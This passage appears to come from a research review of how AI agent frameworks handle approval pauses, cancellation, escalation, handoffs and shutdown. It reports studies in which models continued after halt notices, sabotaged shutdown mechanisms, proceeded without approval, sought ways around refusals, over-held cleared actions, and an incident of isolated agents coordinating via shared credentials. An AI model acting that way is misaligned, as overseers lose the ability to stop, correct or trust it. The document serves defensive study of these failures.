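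| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The percentages in the middle column cover only runs in which the model used the consequential tool. The two DeepSeek results come from different versions.

In total, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), exactly those in which the model had combined the calls. With GPT-4o, Khan found similar rates in LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300), and again every combined request led to an action during the pause.

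The 18% averages four models on three tasks that Khan selected because they trigger the pattern, so it does not estimate how often approval fails in practice. GPT-4o's rate was 44% on those three tasks but 14% across all ten. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to newer models.

The layout of the workflow matters even more. The models requested one consequential action alongside harmless lookups, but Khan's workflow put that action on a separate branch from the approval request. If the developer had attached the approval to the consequential tool itself, that tool would have waited and only the lookups would have run. The experiment confirms that LangGraph doesn't hold a parallel branch when a live model supplies the plan, but it doesn't show that a refund tool with its own approval requirement would pay out early in 18% of runs.

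The rates also depend on how a model receives its requests. Llama almost never combined calls when Khan reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, but it did so in 8% of runs through another provider. To test whether caution explained the low rates, Khan removed the consequential tool from one task. GPT-4o still requested both harmless tools together in 12 of 15 runs, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama never did so in 90 runs through OpenRouter, so caution does not explain their low rates there.

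### Ordinary customer-service tasks

Khan also ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then changed data one action at a time. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included at least one action that changed data, and none of these also included a lookup. If the turns were independent, this result would still be compatible with lookups appearing in up to about 4% of data-changing turns.

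Nine of GPT-4o's 52 turns with a data-changing action contained two or more such actions, while Claude never took more than one in a turn. Khan considers this more severe than combining one action with harmless lookups. If only one of two actions needs approval, the other can change something outside the conversation during the pause, as the e-mail does in the refund example.

Agents request two actions in one reply much more often when the task itself asks for both. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, such as releasing software and notifying the team, and it requested both actions in a single reply in all 500 runs. Khan deliberately chose tasks that need two actions, but tasks that need several are not unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions to 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes to data.

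τ-bench's built-in agent executes only the first tool call in each reply, so a developer who used it unchanged would not encounter problems with parallel calls. Without such a limit, an operator relies on the model to make one call at a time, and that behavior can change with a new model or a differently worded task.

### Would a more reliable workflow engine help?

Temporal is a workflow engine that records each completed piece of work so a program can continue after a crash. Developers who run into replay problems often consider moving to such a system. Khan ran the same kinds of tests on it, with automatic retries switched off so they couldn't affect the results.

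Temporal avoided the replay problem when Khan shut down the program during an approval wait and started a new one. The new program had to reconstruct the run from its history, and it read the recorded result of the earlier action instead of repeating the action.

An action on a parallel branch still took effect while the workflow was waiting for a decision, and a later rejection could not undo it. A tool also still took effect after its timeout. A cancelled tool still finished its work unless it sent heartbeats (regular signals that it is running), because Temporal delivers a cancellation only in response to a heartbeat.

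Khan doesn't count these results as broken expectations, because Temporal's documentation says a tool must cooperate with cancellation and never implies that one waiting branch pauses the others. The difference for operators is that they have been warned. Moving an agent to such an engine keeps it from repeating completed work, but an approval pause still needs a separate check on every action it should hold.

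### Reports from users

Khan searched the six frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other people that directly show one of these failures. The reports, all from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, include six about replay, five about parallel approval requests and two about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after a user cancelled the run or it timed out. LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test, but given this report, that result may not hold for every version or kind of tool.

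None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding, so the evidence that this happens comes entirely from Khan's experiments. The reports describe related faults, such as a node with two open questions that runs again after someone has answered only one. Users might not notice an action taken during the pause, or might blame the tool for it, which could explain why no one reported one.

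The 13 reports show that people outside the study have encountered some of these problems. We can't estimate how often the problems occur from these reports, because nobody knows how many runs had no problem or how many failures went unreported. Most of the reports also concern LangGraph, which has the largest public tracker of the six frameworks.

### Have later versions fixed the problems?

Khan's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also offers a repair for the problems it describes and so has a reason to present them as serious. But the paper also reports the tests that frameworks passed and the τ-bench result that makes the main failure look rare. The probes run without a model or a paid account, so maintainers can check the central claims cheaply. The tests cover specific releases and leave out closed platforms that run agents on a company's own servers.

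LangChain's current documentation covers features introduced in LangGraph 1.2.12, several releases after the version Khan tested. In both the Python and JavaScript documentation, a node still restarts from its beginning when a run resumes. The Python documentation explains how to answer several parallel approval requests, but not what happens to an action on a parallel branch that has no request of its own. Only rerunning the probes could show whether that behaviour has changed since Khan's test.

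The approval guides for the OpenAI Agents SDK describe how a pause is meant to work, but they don't establish whether later versions hold the other calls from the same step. *Airlock* reports that in version 0.24.0, cancelling a run ends async tools the next time they wait but does not stop other tools. This matches what Khan found in version 0.17.7.

According to *Airlock*, CrewAI version 1.15.28 lets developers run their own check before each tool call, although some errors in the check let the call proceed. Developers could build an approval step on this check. The framework still has no command to stop or cancel a run, and replaying one task also reruns every task after it.

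### Resuming as a retry in the Model Context Protocol

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changes how a tool asks a human for information during a call. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains that servers previously tended to keep a connection open and hold the half-finished call in memory while they waited. If the server restarted or the connection closed, the call could be lost.

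Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this method. The client, the part of the agent's software that talks to the tool, now handles the wait:

1. The client calls the refund tool.
2. The server replies that it needs input. It includes the question and a token that records the state of the call, and the request ends there.
3. The client shows the question to a person and collects the answer.
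4. The client sends the original call again, together with the answer and the token.
5. The server checks the token, carries out the refund and reports that the call is complete.

Until the person answers, the server has no half-finished call that could continue. If nobody answers, the client doesn't send the second request. The change therefore removes one source of residual actions, but it makes every resumed call a retry, so any action the tool takes before requesting input can happen again, as in a LangGraph node.

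Suppose the refund tool notifies the warehouse and then asks for confirmation. When the client repeats the call, the tool starts from the beginning and notifies the warehouse again. Model Context Protocol's Ruby documentation, *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, confirms that the tool's code runs again once the answers arrive. According to Model Context Protocol's *multi round trip*, the Python client repeats the call automatically. A developer who writes a single tool call may therefore not notice that the server receives two.

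Caldeira's demonstration avoids this problem. It asks a person to confirm a change that deletes data, and the server returns the question before changing anything. On the agent's side, a LangGraph program puts the pause in its own node, so restarting that node repeats only the question.

The approved call can still run twice if the reply is lost and the client resends the call. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The server can't rely on the request number to recognise a repeat, because the client uses a new number for each attempt, so the server needs an idempotency key or a record of the tokens it has already accepted.

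The token in Caldeira's demonstration expires after five minutes, so the server would refuse a 09:00 approval for the refund requested at 17:58. A longer lifetime would let the morning approval through but leave more time for an accidental repeat. The checks Caldeira describes cover the token's signature, its age and the details of the request, but not whether a client has already used the token.

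## Does the model itself stop once it has escalated or been told to stop?

Even if a framework handles every pause and cancellation correctly, a model that still receives messages can request new actions. Experiments on whether it does so measure three behaviours that are easy to confuse:

- An agent works on past the point where it should escalate. The support agent requests the refund ten times before it files a ticket.
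- An agent continues after a stop message. A supervisor types "stop" into the session, and the agent sends the confirmation e-mail anyway.
- An agent escalates and then tries the triggering action again, like the refund request at 18:02.

Escalating late doesn't itself produce residual actions, but each extra call the agent makes before filing the ticket may take effect afterward.

### Working on past the point of escalation

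Chen and colleagues took 102 software repair tasks that a coding agent could solve and introduced faults into the agent's working environment. Some faults, such as a read-only source folder, need outside help. Others only prevent the agent from testing its work, or disappear after a retry or two. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without the escalate_to_human tool, in runs of up to 80 steps.

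The researchers wrote a rule for each fault to decide when an agent had seen enough. For a write-protected folder, the rule is met once the system has refused a write and the agent has either looked up the folder's owner or tried and failed to change its permissions. The main measure is the number of calls an agent makes after meeting the rule.

When a fault needed outside help, the agents almost always met the rule, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 more calls and used 54.5% of their remaining steps without the escalation tool, compared with 17.5 calls and 25.2% with it. The share of runs that continued until the harness cut them off fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it.

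| Model | Further calls after sufficient evidence, no tool | Runs cut off, no tool | Runs cut off, with tool | Runs with a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
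| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

The tool made the most difference for models that otherwise kept going until the limit. The two Qwen models rarely reached the limit even without it, because they usually ended the run by submitting their work as untested.

A model can take a long time to escalate even with the tool. The agent described earlier that kept trying to write to a protected folder was Gemini 3.5 Flash without the tool. The paper's appendix records that it had enough evidence at step 13, rather than step 5, and then made 67 more calls. In the matching run with the tool, Gemini had enough evidence at step 12 and made 30 more calls before it filed a ticket at step 43.

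Filing a ticket ends the run, so the main experiment can't show what a model does after escalating. The fall to 25.2% therefore shows that models file tickets well before their steps run out, but they might have carried on afterwards if the run had stayed open.

The tool also came with instructions to hand off lasting infrastructure problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tool. Not every call after the evidence point is a mistake, either. In a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder 30B, one fault was a missing software package, which the researchers class as needing outside help. The model never escalated in those runs, yet it solved at least 46 of 100 tasks by writing a correct repair that it couldn't fully test. In the main experiment, this fault accounts for only about 6% of the runs classed as needing outside help.

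### Escalating too early

An escalation tool can also make an agent give up on a problem that would have gone away. One temporary fault rejected two calls and then cleared. With the tool available, agents escalated in ten of the 816 runs with this fault, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by another model. All ten failed because none had saved a repair. In 14 other runs, the same two models also met the fault while editing a file but continued. All 14 produced a repair, and eight passed the tests.

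Across all eight models, the success rate with this fault barely changed (60.0% without the tool and 59.1% with it). Premature handoffs therefore did little harm in this experiment. They could do more in a business where temporary faults are common and tickets wait until morning.

The follow-up also tested a way to help a model that rarely escalates. When the harness detected enough of the same kinds of evidence, it sent the model a reminder with a partly completed ticket. Qwen's escalation rate in runs with lasting faults rose from 16.3% to 42.5%.

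In this experiment, the run continued after the ticket, but only once a script had repaired the environment, so retrying the blocked edit was correct. The experiment therefore leaves out the wait for a human.

### Continuing after a stop message

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether a model stops when it receives a message to stop. An agent had to check a server's health by running a few read-only commands of its choice, such as one that shows free disk space, and then write a summary. After the first or second command, it received a halt notice with instructions to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

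In half of the runs, the notice followed the output of the agent's last command, as it would if the server had issued it. In the other half, it arrived as a separate message in the conversation. The models tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs. On average, they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the health check. The position of the notice affected only whether the models mentioned it. They never did when it was in the command output. When it was a separate message, they always did, typically finishing the task first and then reporting that someone had asked them to stop.

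Munirathinam then repeated the version with the notice in the command output. GPT-4o-mini again never stopped, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. Gemini completed the whole check in all ten runs without a notice, so it hadn't just finished early.

| Task | Position of the notice | Models | Runs that stopped | Runs that mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check | Command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
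| Health check | Separate message | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Health check, repeated | Command output | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Health check, repeated | Command output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Models have a good reason to ignore instructions in command output. An attacker who controls a server could put a false halt notice there, and developers generally want their models to treat such text as data. That could excuse the runs in which the models never mentioned the notice, but not the 20 in which the notice arrived as a message and the models reported it afterwards.

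The models may also have been finishing the task. The health check takes about four commands, and an agent that runs the last two and then reports the halt is less worrying than one that would continue for hours. Munirathinam counts both as failures because the notice rules out any further command. Running two more commands hardly matters in a health check, but the support agent's last two calls might issue the refund and send the e-mail.

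The same models were much more likely to comply when the prohibition came before they started the task. In a separate experiment, as soon as the agent connected, the server displayed a notice prohibiting automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. This notice also reached the agent through a tool, so the models do not overlook everything in tool output. Munirathinam attributes the difference to the agent's commitment to a task it has already begun. But the two notices were also worded differently, and the halt notice came at the end of output the agent had requested for another purpose, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

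### Asking the model and stopping the loop

Munirathinam also compared asking the model to stop with making the harness stop it. In the enforced version, the harness searched each tool result for the halt notice and, if it found one, ended the run before the model could respond. In the other version, the model received the same notice and could either stop or continue. Six models each did 20 runs of both versions on a simulated task.

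The harness stopped all 120 runs, and no tool action followed the notice. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) and took an average of 1.6 further actions per run. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in eight of 100.

The 120 out of 120 result confirms that the code worked with six models, including when a model requested several calls at once. It is not a success rate in the usual sense, because a program that ends the loop whenever it finds a certain text will do so every time unless it has a bug. The code also produced no false alarms in 60 runs without a notice. However, ending the loop doesn't withdraw requests that the harness has already sent.

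The results provide little evidence about the newest models. Of the six tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 is more recent than 2025. No model other than Gemini stopped in more than five runs, so Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in at most five of its 20. None of the halt experiments included GPT-5.6 or any other GPT-5-series model.

Research on more complicated interruptions has found similar results. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was working on a website. Across six models, agents often kept acting on assumptions that the user's new message had made obsolete. In an experiment cited in *The Law of Stop* (2026), some models went further and sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

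### Trying the same action again after escalating

No published study appears to measure how often a model escalates and then repeats the action that caused the escalation. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, the run ends at the escalation ticket, and Munirathinam's agents never escalate. Li's experiment on failed requests could provide this measurement, because the run continues while the agent waits for the simulated operator.

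*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) examines a single case in which an agent in real use appeared to seek permission but went ahead without waiting for an answer. It doesn't show how common this is.

Models repeat failed calls before escalating, though they differ greatly in how often they repeat them exactly. In one fault that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent permanently lost its connection to the working environment. Without the escalation tool, Kimi K2.5 made about 71 more calls after it had enough evidence, and 79% of these were exact copies of earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74, but only 6% were exact copies. Haiku kept changing its requests, so a count of exact repeats would miss most of its attempts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) found that coding agents also sometimes look for a way around a refusal.

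### How the presentation of an error changes what the model does

After an escalation, the failed call usually remains in the conversation, and how the conversation presents the failure may affect whether the model tries the call again. To study this, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models failed tool calls and recorded what each model did next. Depending on the error, the correct response was to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

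Five of the six models in the first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases when a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, where harnesses normally leave it. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models almost always responded correctly. The error was the same in both versions, so whether the models tried again depended on how it was presented.

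The same change prevented a different model from stopping. Llama 3.1 8B kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix, even when the note said "Do not call any tool again," and stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original error message, in 2% with the note attached to the earlier request, and in 100% with the note in a new message.

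This makes the customer's question at 18:02 hard to assess. It is a new user message after a failed call, the same setup that made the Llama models stop. But in the experiment the new message explained the error and told the model to report it, while the customer only asks where the money is. That question could just as well prompt the model to request the refund again.

Woo and colleagues also tested a coding agent whose task required data from a service that refused access. With ordinary error messages, the agent sent the service an average of 7.7 requests when it ran on Qwen3 8B and 3.8 on Qwen3 32B. When software added a note explaining that retrying wouldn't help, the agent sent one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test covered only six tasks per model, and the note changed both the content and position of the message.

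A note of this kind can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. For temporary errors, the note describes a retry as "expected to succeed", which is dangerous advice after a refund has timed out. The researchers say this advice should apply only to calls that are safe to repeat. The software also infers the type of error from its wording, and in one benchmark it gave the wrong advice for 3.9% of explicit errors.

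The first two studies used read-only tools, and none of the tests included a payment or an escalation. The results show that the way an error is presented can make a model repeat a call or stop, but they don't show how often agents do either after handing over a problem.

The wording of a refusal probably matters too. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" encourages the model to try again, and recommends a message stating who refused and that the action did not take place. Joshi considers it an open question whether models still retry the action in another form. After a timeout, a harness can't truthfully report that the refund did not take place. The reply "ticket created" doesn't tell the model who will decide about the refund or that it should leave the refund alone in the meantime.

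### Asking for a human while allowing the action

A model could also escalate and approve the action in the same answer. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) collected answers that would show this if it happened. The benchmark has 106 situations in which an agent is about to do something with real consequences, such as sending a debt notice. The model sees the request, the proposed action and the available evidence, and must decide whether the action should go ahead.

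Each answer has separate fields for whether a human is required and whether the action may proceed, so a model can answer both "human required" and "allowed". The paper doesn't report how often this happened. It scores only the permission field, so this contradictory answer counts as correct when the action should proceed.

The published results set an upper limit for actions that the models should have held. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the majority of five answers allowed such an action in 15 of 1,500 cases (1.0%), so "human required" combined with "allowed" can't have been the majority answer in more than 1.0% of these cases. There is no similar limit for actions that should proceed, because the models allowed most of them.

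The opposite error was far more common: the models held back 28.1% of the actions that the evidence had cleared. In one situation, an agent wants to increase a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks, and all 30 combinations wrongly held the increase back. The benchmark's designers decided which answers were correct, and the situations in which the agent should proceed may be harder. The error rate falls to 19.4% after excluding 17 situations in which the test software had added its own warning flags.

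Each unnecessary hold adds another wait for a human, but SteerBench-Work ends with the model's answer and runs no tools. Serdar and Mertayak say the benchmark doesn't measure what an agent does after a denial.

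## What keeps running in other agents, scheduled jobs and remote services?

A model that stops when it escalates may already have passed work to other programs. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes agents that have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs on its own. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) also covers messages, reservations and credentials that other companies' systems hold. A credential is a digital key that proves a program has permission to act.

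The table shows what such leftovers could look like in the case of the broken chair.

| What remains | Example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agent | The support agent asked a second agent to settle the refund | Stop the helper and any agents it has asked for help |
| Child program | The support agent launched a script that resubmits the refund until it succeeds | End the script separately |
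| Scheduled job | A nightly job submits refunds listed as "pending" | Disable the job or take the refund off its list |
| Trigger | A rule issues a refund whenever the warehouse records a return | Disable the rule and deal with returns it has already picked up |
| Message to another provider | The payment company has accepted the refund request into its queue | Have the payment company refuse the request |
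| Reservation | The payment company has set aside $120 for the refund | Cancel the reservation before it becomes a payment |
| Credential | The helper holds an access token that the support agent passed on | Revoke the token and any tokens derived from it |

Ending the support agent's process closes only that process's own connections. A helper on another computer carries on, often with its own credential.

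### A task that starts when the agent stops

Stopping an agent can start new work. Lu gives the example of a program that launches a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Suppose the shop runs a backup program that checks for a signal from the support agent every minute and, if none arrives, gives the support agent's open cases to a second agent. If an operator stops the support agent at 18:05 because of the refund, the backup program starts the second agent, which finds a refund that still looks unpaid.

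To avoid this, Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown:

1. While agents work, the surrounding software records everything they start, delegate or schedule, and which permissions that work uses. The agents can't edit this record.
2. A shutdown controller uses the record to find related work. It disables any task that the loss of the agent's signal would start. If a service has to stay available, a trusted replacement takes over.
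3. The controller stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
4. An independent verifier looks for processes, pending tasks and permissions that remain.

Steps 2 and 3 are in that order because of the lost signal. In an emergency, the verifier's check comes after the shutdown to avoid delaying it.

The controller also has to deal with saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings, because an agent that starts later may act on them. *Airlock* describes such a case at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents in a security evaluation, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used shared credentials for a package repository to build a message board. Within two days after the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company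 that hosts AI models. These were new runs, so their actions weren't residual actions of the old ones, but the incident shows that ending a run can leave in place the conditions that made its behaviour possible.

Lu's article is a design proposal without an experiment, and it concerns test environments, where one team controls most of the systems. A shop that uses an outside payment company has less control. If the record of delegated work is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated tasks to be safe. The controller may also be unable to undo a change in another organisation's system.

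### Cancelling work at another provider

Once a request has reached another company, an operator can only ask for it to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver "is not obligated" to comply. Zhu and Wang describe a similar rule in A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents give each other tasks. They say it specifies an attempt to cancel but doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work ends.

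Many providers couldn't stop a task immediately even if the protocol required it. A provider can easily discard a task it hasn't yet accepted, but an accepted task may be in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have given credentials to other programs, and one that is nearly finished may complete before the cancellation arrives.

Zhu and Wang use a counterexample to show how misleading the usual signs of a shutdown can be. Applied to the refund, it works like this:

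1. The support agent asks a remote worker program to pay the refund. The worker's queue accepts the message, and the payment company reserves $120.
2. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation.
3. The operator revokes the agent's access token and sees that its process has ended.
4. The worker takes the message from its queue and turns the reservation into a payment.

Every signal the operator received was accurate, but none was about the message in the queue. The confirmation showed that a system had accepted the cancellation, the revocation invalidated one token, and the end of the process showed that one program had stopped. The operator wanted to know whether the run had reached quiescence, the state in which nothing it started can still take effect.

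Waiting doesn't prove that all activity has stopped either. At 23:00, the refund case would have been quiet for almost five hours, but the nightly job would still submit the refund at 02:00. Elapsed time is good evidence only if every system involved refuses the request after a known deadline.

### What other agents do after an alert

*Airlock* measured how much continues when someone stops only the agent that caused a problem. In one test, a planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant read the schedule into its memory, so the error affected its later answers and the commands it sent to a lamp. An alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

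By then, 15 of 81 tasks had used the bad data and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out (medians across runs). If nobody intervened, 13 more wrong commands followed, the first of them 7.6 seconds after the alert. Blocking the schedule at its source at this stage still resulted in 13 wrong commands per run, because the assistant had already read the schedule.

Of the 76 faulty actions that were still preventable in the late-alert tests, only one had been issued when the alert came. The agents that would cause the other 75 had the bad data but hadn't acted on it yet, so an operator who cancelled all pending actions at that moment would have missed those 75.

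*Airlock* proposes a system that records which agent has read which data. After an alert, the system uses these records to find every agent and pending action that depends on the faulty output. It can then pause all the affected work ("full quarantine") or calculate a smaller set of permissions to block. The table compares both methods with the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph. A run counts as clean if no faulty action took effect between the alert and the end of the run.

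| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier saved state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| *Airlock*, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| *Airlock*, selected permissions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

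Cancelling only the faulty agent failed in 30 of 42 runs because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling everything worked but discarded the healthy tasks too.

The result for returning to a saved state looks better than it is. LangGraph had to rerun 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions in the process. These runs still count as clean because the repeated actions weren't faulty, but if they had been refunds, customers would have received them twice.

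Khan found that a cancelled tool can finish on a worker thread. LangGraph's 18 clean runs after a cancellation don't contradict this. Almost none of the faulty actions had been issued when the alert came, so these runs provide little evidence about tools that are already running.

The comparison in the table used fixed programs instead of language models, and the alert always identified the true source of the fault. In a separate smart-home test with real models, runs with Alibaba's Qwen produced 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert without containment, and none with it. The system isn't designed to stop an agent that tries to evade it, and it depends on a central coordinator receiving the records in time. In a stress test with up to 63 sites, the records arrived up to 91 seconds late and only 1 of 22 runs was clean, though the coordinator never reported in those runs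 that it had contained the problem.

### Agents that take over unfinished work

An escalation sometimes goes to another agent before a person, either because the company passes the ticket there or because a cheap model hands a difficult case to a more capable one. The second agent has to work out what the first has finished. If it gets this wrong, it can repeat a completed action or take one that should have waited for approval.

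Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. Their benchmark includes 386 simulated tasks from an order service. In most of them, an earlier agent had already changed a delivery address, and its successor had to handle the remaining request and report the state of the order. The successor received either a word-for-word transcript of the last part of the conversation or a structured note of the same length that listed the facts, earlier decisions, completed actions and remaining work.

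Six models each continued 386 tasks, giving 2,316 continuations for each kind of handoff. The successor repeated the same address update in 18 continuations with the structured note (0.8%) and 12 with the recent transcript (0.5%). These numbers are too small to show that structured notes cause more repetition. In 19 tasks, both kinds of handoff clearly stated that the update was complete. The successor still repeated it in 2 of 114 continuations with the structured note, both from the same task, and in none of 114 with the transcript.

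In that task, only the final report remained. Claude checked the order and submitted the report. Qwen changed the address again and never submitted a report, although it submitted one correctly when it received the transcript. So a clear record doesn't always prevent an agent from repeating a completed action.

The low rates show that current models rarely redo a simple update when they can see it in the record and have little reason to change anything. They don't measure how often a successor would repeat a refund after a timeout, when the record doesn't show whether the refund went through. Each successor could call its model at most four times, which left few chances for a late repeat, and the benchmark covers only one handoff per task. A repeated address update is harmless, unlike a second refund. Even at these rates, a company with 10,000 such handoffs a day would have about 50 to 80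 repeated actions a day.

Better notes improved the successors' reports more than their actions. Successors correctly reported the completed action in 77.3% of continuations with the transcript and 87.3% with the structured note. The share of continuations with no more than one update call stayed at about 95%. Most of the failures on that second measure were outside the successor's control, because in 15 of the 386 tasks the earlier agent had made several update calls before the handoff.

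### Checking the rest of the plan first

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep a model that takes over a task from starting it again. In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model pays the invoice, and a second model takes over before the receipt is sent. The second model must not pay again, but it can't report success yet.

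Their method has three stages:

1. Before the successor makes any suggestions, software writes down what is settled and what remains to be done. It takes completed actions from the receipts that the tools returned. The successor can't change this list.
2. The successor plans all the remaining work. Where possible, it tries the plan on a copy of the environment, so nothing happens in the real one.
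3. The software compares the whole plan with the list. It rejects a plan that would repeat a completed action or leave out a remaining one. Only then can the successor change anything, and the task counts as finished only when receipts from the real tools confirm every step.

The second stage matters because checking actions one by one can't detect a missing action. If the successor forgets to send the receipt, there is no action to reject. A complete plan shows that the step is missing while there is still time to add it.

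Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tool-use tasks. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, started each task and handed difficult ones to GPT-5.5. The average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 69.6% when GPT-5.5 did every task alone, and the average cost was 34.6% of the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone. When GPT-5.5 took over from the same points without the method, the success rate was 58.9%, lower than when it did the whole task itself.

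In an audit, the list of remaining work contained 62 of the 68 changes that the tasks required. Later checks caught four of the six omissions, and the other two led to false reports of success. None of 50 approved plans in the audit contained a change that the record didn't support, though with a sample this small, the true rate of such plans could be as high as 5.8%.

Deng and colleagues don't report how often a successor tried to repeat an action, so we can't tell from their results how many duplicate payments the method would prevent. Relying on receipts could also be a weakness when a failure leaves it unclear whether an action went through. The software might list a refund without a receipt as still owed and approve a plan to pay it again. The method would need a separate category for actions with unknown outcomes.

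### When a required approval becomes a formality

A handoff can also weaken a prohibition. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the required security approval is missing. The handoff note still mentions the approval but calls it "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks for the summary to be sent anyway.

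In the experiment, a reviewer with full information identified the problem, a separate model call wrote the handoff note, and an executor chose an action using the note and the task's goal, without access to the full policy. The researchers varied how the note was produced across 1,296 runs, and the reviewer had correctly recognised the problem in every run.

When the note passed on the prohibition unchanged, the executor never requested a forbidden action. When the note left the next agent to resolve the approval, the executor requested one in 60.8% of 120 runs. Repeated summarising weakened the prohibition in 97.2% of 72 notes, but only 31.9% of the 72 runs ended in a forbidden request. The executor sometimes made the right choice despite a bad note, so a safe result doesn't mean the note was good.

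The researchers then gave 64 notes, most of them damaged, to executors again in 128 runs. The executors requested a forbidden action in 85.2% of them. This fell to zero when the researchers added four pieces of information to the notes: that the action must stop, what condition is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. In the refund example, the next agent could read in the note that it must not issue another refund until the payments team has confirmed what happened to the first one, and that it should meanwhile tell the customer the case is under review.

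Telling the executor to check for authorisation also helped, reducing forbidden requests to 1.6% without any change to the notes. But another agent that later reads the same note without the instruction can still make the same mistake.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in real companies. The researchers designed several of the conditions to weaken the prohibition, and they told the executor to trust the note and not to stop for caveats alone. All the tasks were synthetic, and no agent sent anything. The experiment does show that a successor can know an approval is missing and still go ahead, so merely mentioning the approval in a ticket isn't enough to prevent this.

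### Tracing permissions to their source

Finding and stopping every helper, job and message individually is difficult. Zhu and Wang instead withdraw the original permission that all of this work depends on, which they call an authorization root. In the refund case, this might be the shop's permission for the support run to handle the customer's return. The helper's token and the request in the payment company's queue both derive from that permission.

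The procedure has five steps:

1. A central ledger retires the root's current version. From that moment, no program can use it to issue or extend a permission. The ledger also fixes a list of the systems involved and of the messages already sent between them.
2. Software follows the recorded permissions from the root to every task, credential and message that uses them.
3. Each system that can carry out an action installs a fence, a check that refuses any further request based on the retired permission.
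4. Each system accounts for the work it has. It may have ended the work, accepted an action before the fence was in place, or moved the work to another valid permission.
5. A verifier combines the reports from all the systems.

Retiring the root doesn't stop a refund request that is already on its way, so the payment service has to enforce the fence. Suppose the service numbers its log entries and the fence is entry 500. A refund accepted as entry 499 counts as earlier work, but the service must refuse the same request at entry 501. The comparison uses only the service's own log, so different companies' clocks don't have to agree.

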